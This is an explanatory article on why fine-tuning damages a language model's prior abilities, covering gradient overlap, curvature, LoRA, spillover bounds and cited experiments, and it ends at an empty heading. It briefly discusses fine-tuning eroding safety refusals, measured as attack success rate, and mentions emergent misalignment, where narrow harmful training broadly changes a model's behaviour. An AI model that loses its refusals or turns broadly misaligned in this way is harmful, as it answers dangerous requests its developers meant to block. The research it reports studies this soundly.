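# Why fine-tuning disturbs what a pretrained model already does, and the case for minimal updates

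## What does fine-tuning change in a model, and how is damage measured?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network on a small, specific dataset, after a much larger first round of training on broad data. Developers use it to turn a general language model into a medical assistant, a coding tool or a chatbot that declines dangerous requests. It costs much less than the first round and usually makes the model better at the new task. But it often also causes unintended changes, such as in the model's knowledge of unrelated subjects, its ability to follow instructions, or its refusal of harmful requests. Researchers have studied the general problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. One family of remedies keeps the change to the model as small as possible, which requires a definition of "small".

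### Weights and the gradient step

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers. Each layer transforms that list, mostly by multiplying it by large grids of numbers called weight matrices, whose entries are the weights. For example, a matrix with the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) turns the input (1, 1) into the output (2, 4), because each output number is a weighted sum of the inputs. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. A chemistry question and a request for a poem pass through largely the same matrices, so changing a matrix to improve the response to one can also change the response to the other.

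Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight were increased separately. A gradient step moves each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate (the factor that sets the step size) is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. Fine-tuning repeats such steps, often thousands of times, over batches of examples. Parameter drift is the movement of the weights during fine-tuning, and the weight update, written ΔW, is the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones.

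Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal of ordinary fine-tuning as finding the weights that maximise

Σ over (x, y) in Z, Σ over t, of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where Z is the new dataset, x a prompt, y its example answer and yₜ the answer's t-th token. The sum covers Z and nothing else. If Z holds only English biology questions, an update that ruins the model's French leaves the sum exactly as it was, and no later step has any reason to repair the damage. The pretrained weights enter only as the starting point. That gives some protection, since a weight with no influence on the new answers has a gradient of zero and stays put. But a weight that matters to both French and biology moves to suit biology alone.

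The obvious way to preserve a model's old abilities is to mix earlier training data into the new set, a practice called replay. But *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out that the pretraining data of most modern models is partly or wholly proprietary, so people who fine-tune someone else's model rarely have access to it.

### Successive stages on one set of weights

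A language model goes through several rounds of training before release, each starting from the weights the previous round produced. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of text drawn mostly from the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of a pretrained model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and may continue with more questions of the same kind. Instruction tuning then trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts it further towards answers that people prefer or that a program can check. For DeepSeek's R1 model, these later stages took about 5% of the computing, though the share has grown since. They include safety training, which uses examples and rewards that favour refusing harmful requests.

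When a hospital or a hobbyist fine-tunes a finished model, the same weights go through another round of training, and its gradient steps act on the results of all the earlier rounds at once. Researchers usually call the starting point the pretrained model even if it has already had instruction or safety training, as *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) does.

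In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce fixed example answers that a person or another model wrote. Its objective is the sum above. In on-policy training, the model writes its own answers during training, a grader scores them, and each step makes the better answers more probable and, in most versions, the worse ones less probable. Reinforcement learning usually works this way. Many developers add a penalty, absent from plain SFT, for moving away from the starting model's output probabilities.

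Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced, restricts how the weights can change. It freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so the model starts out identical to the original. The rank (the inner width of the product BA) limits the number of directions in an update, but not its magnitude. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, against nearly 16.8 million in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues wanted to save memory and storage, and for GPT-3 they cut the size of a stored fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They do not list protecting old abilities among LoRA's advantages.

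### Describing the size of a change

The length, or norm, of an update is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. If only two weights change, by 0.03 and 0.04, the length is 0.05. This measure takes the least computation. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), a comparison of training algorithms, reports it alongside benchmark results for versions of one model fine-tuned on mathematics with different algorithms.

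The length of an update doesn't show which directions it changes. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength, the factor by which the matrix stretches an input along that input direction. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples inputs along the first axis and leaves those along the second unchanged, so its singular directions are the two axes, with strengths 3 and 1. Two updates of the same length can have different effects because one may disturb a strong direction of the pretrained matrix and the other a weak one. The rank of a matrix is the number of directions with a strength above zero, so a LoRA update of rank 8 has at most eight such directions.

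To compare what two models put out, researchers mostly use the KL divergence between their probability distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum weights each outcome by its probability under the first distribution, so the order matters. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 before fine-tuning (P), and 0.99 and 0.01 afterwards (Q). Then KL(P‖Q) is 1.61, while KL(Q‖P) is 0.64. The divergence is largest when an outcome that is plausible under the first distribution has almost no probability under the second. Lambert shows that SFT amounts to minimising the divergence with the target answers' distribution first, while reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model minimises it with the trained model's distribution first.

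Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum in a given direction. If a step of length 0.1 raises the loss on old data by 0.5 in one direction and by 0.005 in another, the curvature is a hundred times as high in the first direction. Cosentino (2026) explains in *PLATE* that training has already brought a pretrained model's gradient on the old data close to zero, so curvature largely determines how much a small step raises the loss on that data.

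The Fisher information matrix similarly measures how strongly small weight changes in each direction alter a model's output probabilities. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate it from examples. For each example, they take the gradient of the log-probability of a given answer and multiply it by itself (as a column times a row), then average the resulting matrices. If a model has two weights, and two examples give the gradients (3, 0) and (1, 0), the average has (9 + 1)/2 = 5 in the diagonal entry for the first weight and 0 everywhere else. To a first approximation, a small weight change then affects the probabilities of those answers only through the first weight. The matrix's largest eigenvalue gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Guo and colleagues use it as their measure of curvature, calculated separately for refusals and science questions.

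### Testing before and after

Forgetting is a measured drop in an ability that the model had before fine-tuning, whether or not the knowledge is still stored in the weights. Cosentino defines it as the loss on the old task after fine-tuning minus the loss before. A language model's old task is something like predicting all written text, so in practice researchers run the same benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used six for its language models, including tests of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Spillover is a wider term for any change in outputs on inputs that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect, including changes that don't lower any benchmark score.

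The usual measure of safety is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Guo and colleagues give the model requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, have a second language model judge each reply, and report the percentage of unsafe replies as the attack success rate. For a safety-trained model, this rate should be near zero before fine-tuning.

Average accuracy can hide forgetting, because a model that loses 20 correct answers out of 100 and gains 20 others keeps the same score. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compare answers question by question, counting changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. They also correct for guessing, because a lucky guess before training followed by a wrong answer afterwards looks like lost knowledge. If accuracy on a four-option test falls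 from 80% to 70%, then by their formula lucky guesses made up 6.7% of all answers before training, and 30% of these should become wrong afterwards by chance. Chance therefore accounts for two percentage points of the apparent forgetting. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, which oversimplifies how models err.

Scores also mix ability with answer format. In *MeditronFO* (2026), which fine-tuned several open models on medical data, Apertus-70B's average score on three general benchmarks fell from 53.63 to 42.68. Most of that fall came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase. About a third of the IFEval loss disappeared when a different model wrote the training answers, so part of the damage came from copying the style of those answers. Results also depend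 on which benchmarks are included. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* leaves out benchmarks on which the score improved, which is reasonable for isolating losses but cannot show the net change. *CapTrack* (2026) finds that most earlier studies test only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use.

These figures mean little without the score on the new task, because a model that has barely been trained will have forgotten almost nothing but also learned very little. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore train dozens of models under different settings and plot new-task performance against old-task performance. They then compare the methods' Pareto frontiers, the sets of results where no other setting improves one score without lowering the other.

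*MemSFT* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows why we need to measure both the gain on the trained tasks and the loss on others. Wang, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on tasks about DNA, RNA and protein sequences. SFT of all the weights gained 32.3 points on those tasks and lost an average of 13.5 points across five general benchmarks. LoRA gained 27.0 points and lost 17.1. LoRA did more damage here despite training fewer parameters, but these results cover only one setting per method, and other LoRA settings might have given a better trade-off between gain and loss.

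### From addition sums to language models

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve the number one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the 17 that involve two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts that correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials, to 1% after five more, and to none by the fifteenth. By contrast, people who learn one list of word pairs after another forget gradually. French traced the network's collapse to its single set of shared weights, which also let such networks generalise. Early follow-up work found that some networks that seemed to have lost everything relearned the old material very quickly, an effect called savings. It also found that pretraining on a random sample of a field eliminated catastrophic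 interference when the field had enough internal regularity. Language models still forget despite their enormous pretraining, but studies disagree about how much. In a study by Luo and colleagues that Harmon and colleagues review, scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, dropped by about 10%, and forgetting was worse in larger models. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 commonly used models with their starting points and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with less in larger models.

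In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported much heavier losses. They tested 19 language models before and after SFT. Sixteen were popular downloads specialised in mathematics or coding, and the team trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals from English descriptions. Scores on general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average.

| Models | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
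| Mathematics (8) | Competition problems solved (%) | 11.3 | 56.0 |
| Mathematics (8) | Instructions followed, IFEval (%) | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Coding (8) | Programming problems solved (%) | 20.1 | 55.5 |
| Coding (8) | Questions answered in conversation (%) | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Nutrition (3) | Error of estimates (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 |
| Nutrition (3) | Non-food requests recognised as such (%) | 98.8 | 22.6 |
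| Nutrition (3) | Reply in the language of the request (%) | 77.3 | 1.9 |

A nutrition model that received the text "Hello, world!" replied with a carbohydrate value. The findings of Tang and colleagues probably differ from those of Harmon and colleagues largely because they used different tests. Harmon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about knowledge and reasoning, while Tang and colleagues mainly tested whether a model does what it is asked. When Harmon and colleagues checked wrong answers by hand, they also found weaker instruction following. For example, a model specialised in coding might answer a question about a US president and then go on to write code.

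### Three meanings of "minimal update"

All three of the meanings below suppose that the model has learned the new task equally well; they differ in what should stay small.

*Least weight movement* means choosing the shortest ΔW, which requires no test prompts or old data. But a long ΔW can have little or no effect on the outputs. In many networks, doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out of it changes the weights considerably but leaves the outputs exactly the same. Cosentino proves that if every layer's ΔW gives zero when it multiplies the numbers that layer receives on old inputs, the old outputs do not change, however long ΔW is.

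*Least change in outputs* means choosing the update with the smallest divergence between the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. The result depends on the order in which the two distributions are compared and, more seriously, on which prompts are used. Shenfeld and colleagues measure the divergence on the new task, because nobody can list all the old ones, while Cosentino's analysis concerns outputs on the old data. An average over prompts can also hide a rare but important change. If harmful requests make up one prompt in a thousand, and fine-tuning produces a KL divergence of 2 on each, they add 0.002 to the average. A slightly chattier tone on every prompt could easily add more.

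*Least change in a chosen behaviour* picks the update that keeps a behaviour, such as the refusal rate, where it was. It allows large changes to the weights and to everything else the model does, so it protects only the behaviours that someone names in advance and tests for. A developer who checked only refusals in the nutrition models would not have noticed that the models had almost entirely stopped replying in the user's language.

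## Why does training on a few examples change answers to unrelated questions?

The nutrition models that Tang and colleagues tested were fine-tuned only on descriptions of meals, but their replies to a greeting changed too. Different inputs share the same weights, so a training step on one input can change the answer to another. To a first approximation, the change is proportional to the overlap between the two inputs' gradients.

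### The overlap between two gradients

Take a model that puts out a single number f(x) for an input x. Let g(x) be the gradient of that output, rather than of the loss, with respect to the weights. A training step on an input x₁ moves the weights along g(x₁):

ΔW = s · g(x₁)

Here s is the learning rate multiplied by the rate at which the loss falls as the output rises, so it is positive if the output on x₁ ought to go up. For a small step, the output on a second input x₂ then changes by

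g(x₂) · ΔW = s · (g(x₁) · g(x₂))

The term in brackets is the overlap, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. It equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the gradients are perpendicular, the step doesn't change the output on x₂. If the overlap is negative, the output on x₂ moves in the opposite direction to the output on x₁. The overlap is the same in either order, so if training on x₁ disturbs x₂, training on x₂ disturbs x₁.

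Gradients for unrelated questions can overlap even in a model with billions of weights. Random lists of numbers that long would almost always be nearly perpendicular, but gradients are not random. At any one weight matrix, the overlap between two gradients is the overlap between the numbers that enter the matrix for each input, multiplied by the overlap between the two outputs' sensitivities to the numbers that leave it. Two questions that seem unrelated to a human reader can therefore overlap if the model represents them by similar numbers at that point.

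A model with two weights shows what this means for minimal updates. It multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results, so the gradient of its output with respect to the weights is the input. Let x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose we want to raise the output on x₁ by 1. Adding (1, b) to the weights achieves this for any b.

| Update | Length | Change on x₁ | Change on x₂ |
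|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1.25 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |

The shortest update is therefore not the least disruptive. Gradient descent on x₁ alone always arrives at (1, 0), because every step is a multiple of x₁. The second weight stays unchanged unless training also uses information about x₂, which projection methods try to supply.

A penalty on distance from the starting weights does not help here either. If the penalty counts as much as the error on x₁, training stops at (0.5, 0). The output on x₁ rises by 0.5 and the output on x₂ by 0.3, so the model learns half as much, but the output on x₂ still changes by 0.6 for each unit learned on x₁.

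### The same step in a language model

A language model derives its token probabilities from scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how learning one example changes such a model's predictions on others. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, the formula for one step on an example x, measured at another input x′, is

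Δ log π(y | x′) = −η A K G + a remainder of order η²

where π(y | x′) is the probability of answer y and η is the learning rate. G holds the error on the training example: for each token, the predicted probability minus 1 if the token is correct and minus 0 if it is not. K is the overlap again, now a square table with an entry for every pair of tokens. A accounts for the fact that probabilities must add up to 1, so a token becomes more probable only if its logit rises by more than the weighted average of all logits.

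The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its features, and the output layer multiplies these by a final matrix to get the logits. K has two parts. One comes from changing the output layer and depends only on how much the two inputs' features overlap. The other comes from changing everything before that layer. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, compared the features of different prompts and answers in two open models. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. The lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04, so no pair in the sample pointed in opposing directions.

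Tomihari proves that, as a consequence, if feature overlaps are never negative, the output-layer part of a step that rewards a token raises that token's probability proportionally more than any other token's in every context. Tomihari studies reinforcement learning, but the gradient of supervised fine-tuning has the same form, so the same algebra applies. The earlier layers' contribution to K responds more finely to context and can offset the effect.

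*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports a leak of this kind. After training on a false statement that mammals came to earth 79 million years ago, a model also answered "79" when asked about mammals' running speed, the distance they travelled and their DNA content. Mundane facts leaked much less, as the formula would suggest, because the model already predicts them well and so the error G is small. But randomly jumbled facts also leaked much less, and the model must have predicted those badly, so the size of the error cannot be the whole explanation.

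*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a larger experiment with 1,320 texts written to test such leaks. The probability a model gave a text's key words before training predicted how strongly the new content later appeared in unrelated contexts. This is also consistent with a role for G, which depends on the same probabilities.

The formula covers one step, but fine-tuning may take thousands, and the gradients change along the way. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports Ren and Sutherland's finding that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) studies how far a fine-tuned model departs from its linearised version, in which the gradients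 keep their starting values. It proves an upper limit on the gap when training penalises distance from the pretrained weights, though too strong a penalty stops the model from learning the task well. It also cites earlier experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning did not always stay close to the linearised version. The overlap formula is therefore a better guide to short fine-tunes than to long ones.

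### Tests on edited facts

Knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to replace a single fact, offers a direct test because researchers can check thousands of other facts afterwards. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computed the cosine between the gradients of two facts before editing one of them. It used two editing methods, mainly on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. The cosine correlated, at as high as 0.85, with how well an edit spread to related facts that it should have affected.

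How much the gradients of two sentences overlap depends on how the model encodes them, which may have little to do with how they are logically related. After researchers edited the models to output that Leonardo DiCaprio was a Syrian citizen, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The edited claim and its negation have very similar gradients. In a Chinese–English model, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages were almost perpendicular, and edits made in one language mostly did not carry over to the other.

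Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation, however, for facts that an edit should leave unchanged. They take this to suggest that their measure applies specifically to knowledge that should change. This is a negative result for the study of spillover, which concerns the facts that should stay the same.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, measured how much editing one fact changes a model's output on another. For each of three models, they drew 1,000 pairs from a collection of 11,427 facts and edited one fact in each pair by five different methods. The cosine between the two facts' gradients predicted the ranking of these changes only moderately, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.69. The cosine between their internal activations at a single middle layer predicted it much better, with correlations from 0.70 to 0.92.

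Activations predict spillover better than gradient cosines probably in part because these editing methods rewrite matrices in a few middle layers instead of taking a step along the gradient of the whole model, so the inputs to those layers matter most. A cosine also leaves out the lengths of the gradients, which the formula includes. Baser and colleagues chose their pairs to cover a wide range of disturbance, which tends to make correlations higher than they would be for facts picked at random. The experiments therefore support the general idea that shared internal representation carries spillover, but they do not show that the cosine between full gradients reliably predicts it.

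### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that, under certain conditions, spillover cannot be smaller than a certain amount. They consider a model fine-tuned on m examples and an evaluation population, any set of inputs whose outputs should stay the same. They measure spillover as half the average squared change in output on that population.

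The tangent space is the set of all linear combinations of the m examples' gradients at the pretrained weights. With 32 examples and one output number, it has at most 32 dimensions, however many weights the model has. The tangent-space overlap, γ, measures how much steps in this space change the model's output on the evaluation population. It is the smallest typical (root-mean-square) change, to first order, that any step of length 1 in the tangent space causes. In matrix terms, γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of g(x)g(x)ᵀ over the evaluation population, restricted to the tangent space.

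With the outputs at their ordinary scale, the theorem is then

spillover ≥ c · (γ ‖r₀‖ / σ)²

where ‖r₀‖ is the length of the list of errors on the m examples before fine-tuning, σ is the most that the list of outputs on those examples can change per unit of weight movement, and c is a constant. In the two-weight example, the tangent space is the line through (1, 0). A unit step along it changes the output on x₂ by 0.6, so γ = 0.6, while ‖r₀‖ and σ are both 1. The actual spillover is half of 0.6², or 0.18, which the bound matches exactly with c = ½.

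The proof starts from the fact that the weights must move to fit the data. If a unit of movement changes the training outputs by at most σ, then removing an error of ‖r₀‖ takes a movement of at least ‖r₀‖/σ in a linear model, and at least half that in the non-linear models the theorem covers. Each step of gradient descent combines the gradients of the training examples, and these gradients hardly change direction as long as the weights stay close to where they began. Nearly all of the update therefore lies in the tangent space, where every unit of movement disturbs the evaluation population by at least γ. Multiplying the minimum movement by γ gives the bound. The rest of the proof shows that the corrections for non-linearity are too small to cancel the effect if the initial errors are small enough.

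Theorists call training "lazy" when the weights barely move, and had mostly used this idea to explain why large networks train reliably. Awasthi and colleagues use it to explain spillover. They argue that because the update is small, it cannot leave the directions that cause spillover. Their claim that spillover is unavoidable applies only to gradient descent on the new examples alone. The update (1, −0.75) fits the same example with no spillover.

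Awasthi and colleagues generated two artificial populations of inputs, A and B. They trained small models on both, changed the target values of a few examples from A, fine-tuned the models on those examples, and measured how much the outputs on B shifted. The models were a linear model, a two-layer network and a network with a single attention layer, the component language models use to combine information from different tokens.

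In one set of runs, the inputs of A and of B each lay close to a six-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces shared between zero and six dimensions. With 32 fine-tuning examples, average spillover rose as the number of shared dimensions went from zero to six, from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model (about 60 times) and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model (about 24 times). The average squared distance between an input from A and one from B stayed the same because both populations were centred on zero and kept their spread, so distance between inputs cannot explain the increase.

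In another set of runs, the researchers kept the centre of B fixed and increased its spread, so that its inputs lay farther from those of A. Spillover rose, which shows that distance by itself does not protect an input. The rise cannot be attributed to distance alone, however, because a wider spread also means larger inputs, and in a linear model larger inputs turn the same weight change into a larger output change.

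Awasthi and colleagues also added a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. In the attention model with 100 examples, the penalty substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large wherever A and B overlapped strongly. As a check, they fine-tuned the attention model on edited examples from both populations together, and it fitted them well, so difficulty in learning B does not by itself explain why the outputs on B changed.

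The theorem assumes squared error, while language models train on the log-probabilities of tokens, and the largest model in the experiments has only one attention layer. The bound also weakens as the dataset grows, because γ is the smallest effect over all directions in the tangent space and each new example can add a direction. If one direction has no effect on the evaluation population, γ is zero and the bound is uninformative, however disruptive the other directions are. The bound is therefore probably not useful for a typical fine-tune on thousands of examples. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that tangent-space overlap could explain emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data changes a model's behavior broadly, but they note that this needs testing on real language models.

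### Feature distortion and the output layer

An older explanation of fine-tuning damage came from image classification. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studied models that get a new output layer, usually with random starting weights, before they are fine-tuned on a new task. In its account, the damage arises because fine-tuning changes the output layer, which all inputs share, but leaves the features of some inputs unadjusted.

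Their argument uses a network with two linear layers, and a tiny version can illustrate it. The first layer combines two input numbers into one feature with the weights (1, 1), and the output layer multiplies that feature by v. The correct answer is the sum of the two inputs, so the pretrained feature is already correct and v should be 1. The fine-tuning data contain only the input (1, 0) with the answer 1, and v starts at 0.

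If we freeze the first layer and train v alone, v reaches 1 and the model is right on every input. If we train both layers with very small steps, v and the first feature weight rise together until their product is 1, with v at about 0.79 and the weight at about 1.27. The second feature weight stays at 1 because the second input number is always 0 in the training data. The model then answers correctly on (1, 0) but gives about 0.79 on (0, 1), where the answer should be 1. Stopping earlier would not have helped, because v rises steadily from 0 and is closest to 1 at the end of training.

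Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. When the pretrained features are good enough, the model has an error on inputs outside the span of the training data at every point during full fine-tuning. The lower bound on this error depends on how far the initial output layer is from the right one. They therefore propose training the output layer first, with everything else frozen, and then fine-tuning the whole model. In the small example, the first stage already brings the error to zero, so the second doesn't distort the features.

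They tested this on ten image benchmarks in which the test pictures differ from the training pictures. In one, the models learned to classify satellite images of North America and then had to classify images of Africa and Europe.

| What they trained | Accuracy on familiar kinds of images (%) | Accuracy on shifted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
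| Output layer first, then all layers | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Overfitting does not explain the gap. When Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images themselves to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning reached 61.3%, still below the 67.1% from training only the output layer. Full fine-tuning did better on the two benchmarks where the shift was slight.

The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. On one animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. Familiar images' features moved more, as predicted, but in the linear theory features outside the span of the training data do not move at all. Training the output layer first cut both movements to about a twentieth. Another limitation is that these tests measure how well a newly learned task carries over to unfamiliar images, rather than how much the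 model forgets.

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) repeated the comparison with RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019 that researchers often use to classify text. Training the output layer first again reduced feature movement, often about tenfold, and the paper gives an additional reason. When the output layer trains alone, its weights grow, from a length of about 1 to about 120 on Amazon reviews, so a tiny change in the features is then enough to change the output a lot.

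But the benefit for unfamiliar inputs largely disappeared. The table shows average results for models trained to judge the sentiment of Amazon reviews and then tested on the same task with three other collections of text.

| What they trained | Feature movement | Accuracy on the other collections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 0 | 49.8 |
| All layers | 19.3 | 56.4 |
| Output layer first, then all layers | 2.1 | 57.1 |
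| LoRA | 8.0 | 58.3 |
| Output layer first, then LoRA | 2.2 | 54.8 |

Training the output layer first gained 0.7 points over full fine-tuning, which is within the variation between runs, and it made LoRA worse. Training only the output layer, which had beaten full fine-tuning on shifted images, came last by a wide margin, so keeping the features fixed did not reliably keep the model accurate. Kumar and colleagues limit their prediction to models whose features are already good, and perhaps RoBERTa's were not good enough for this task without adjustment.

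The original argument also applies less directly to today's chatbots, because it depends on a new output layer that starts out wrong. A model that generates text normally keeps its output layer from pretraining. Tomihari's 2026 study tested training this layer first in reinforcement learning. The rewards improved faster, but through a different mechanism than in supervised fine-tuning, and the aim was to speed up learning, not to protect old abilities.

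## Why can a short step do more harm than a long one?

A pretrained model's loss on its old data has a gradient close to zero, so the damage a step does to old abilities depends mainly on curvature. Because curvature differs enormously between directions, a short step in a steep direction can do more harm than a long step in a flat one.

### The quadratic rule

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, measure the loss of a skill as the drop in the average log-probability that the model gives to good answers. They assume that before fine-tuning the model's probabilities matched the ideal ones exactly, though they add that weaker conditions would do. The drop then equals KL(P‖Q), where P is the distribution before fine-tuning and Q the one after. This divergence is zero when the weights have not moved and can never be negative, so it starts at a minimum,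 where its slope is zero. For a small update, the first term that matters is the quadratic one:

lost performance ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here Δθ is the weight update written as one column of numbers, and F is the Fisher information matrix, averaged over answers the model itself would give.

F is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of an answer's log-probability, so ΔθᵀFΔθ is the average of (g · Δθ)². The estimated divergence is therefore half the average squared dot product of the update with the gradients of the old answers. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and an update moves them to 0.6 and 0.4. To first order, the log-probabilities change by +0.2 and −0.2. These changes average to zero, but half the average of their squares is 0.02, close to the exact divergence of 0.0204.

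For a step in a single direction, the rule reduces to half the curvature times the square of the step's length. The table shows the results for a model with one steep direction (curvature 100) and one flat direction (curvature 0.01).

| Steep movement | Flat movement | Length of update | Lost performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | ½ × 0.01 × 5² = 0.125 |
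| 0.1 | 5 | 5.001 | 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 |

The flat step is 50 times as long as the steep one but does a quarter as much damage. The last row combines the two steps into one that points almost entirely along the flat direction, yet the small steep part causes 80% of the damage.

The rule holds only near the starting point. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Watts, Li and colleagues tested a version of it by fine-tuning small language models, with 60 million weights, on computer code and comparing the predicted rise in pretraining loss with the actual rise for each update. The rule usually overestimated the damage, so in these experiments it worked as a rough upper limit on forgetting, and a loose one for large updates. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates, but less accurate at higher rates and for models with longer pretraining.

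### Random steps and real ones

In a model with billions of weights, a simple argument suggests that fine-tuning on an unrelated task should do almost no harm. Suppose the update has length η and points in a random direction in a space of n dimensions. On average, each weight then receives 1/n of the squared length, and the products of two different weights' changes average to zero. Only the diagonal entries of F contribute, and their sum is the trace, Tr(F), which also equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues. This gives

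expected cost ≈ η² Tr(F) / 2n

If a model has a billion weights, and the loss has a curvature of 100 in 1,000 perpendicular directions and none in the others, the trace is 100,000 and the average curvature is 0.0001. A step of length 0.1 in a steep direction raises the loss by 0.5. A random step of the same length raises it by about 0.0000005, a millionth as much, and would need a length of 100 to raise it by 0.5.

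Springer, Lee and colleagues prove this result and then argue that fine-tuning does not meet its conditions. The update combines gradients of the new examples, while the relevant curvature comes from gradients of the old answers. Any overlap between the two tilts the update towards steep directions. F also changes as the weights move. Even if the first gradient avoids the steep directions, the curvature of the new task's loss can bend the path into them. They use this bending to explain why safety training breaks.

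*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) offers an unusually direct comparison of random and directed movement. Hoy, Wang and Pan used two methods to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion weights, on four tasks in succession: arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. One method, GRPO, is a common form of reinforcement learning that follows gradients. The other, evolution strategies, uses no gradients. At each step it made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to every weight of each copy, scored the copies on the task, and moved the model by the average of the noise, weighted by the scores.

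The two methods reached broadly similar accuracy on the new tasks. For example, when trained only on the arithmetic puzzles, the model solved 75.1% of them with 100 steps of evolution strategies and 74.5% with GRPO. But the results after all four tasks show that the updates were very different.

| Measure | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length of update | 173.0 | 1.84 |
| Weights that barely changed (%) | 2.1 | 87.7 |
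| Change in general knowledge, MMLU (points) | −3.7 | +0.8 |
| Change in instruction following, IFEval (points) | +2.2 | −1.3 |

Hoy and colleagues explain the extra length as a random walk. In directions that have no effect on the reward, the scores carry no information, so noise accumulates. The expected squared length of this accumulated noise is α²Td/N, where α is the step size, T the number of steps, d the number of weights and N the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d ≈ 4 billion and N = 30, this gives a length of about 87 after the first task, close to the 87.3 they measured.

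They then moved the weights by increasing amounts along each update's direction and tested the model on MMLU and IFEval. At the same length, the GRPO direction lowered scores more than the evolution-strategies direction or random ones. GRPO did limited harm because it hardly moved the weights. The evolution-strategies update did much less harm per unit of length, but it was 94 times as long, and the model still lost some general knowledge. Length and direction both affect the harm, but the opposite results on the two benchmarks could not have been predicted from either.

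### Basins in benchmark scores

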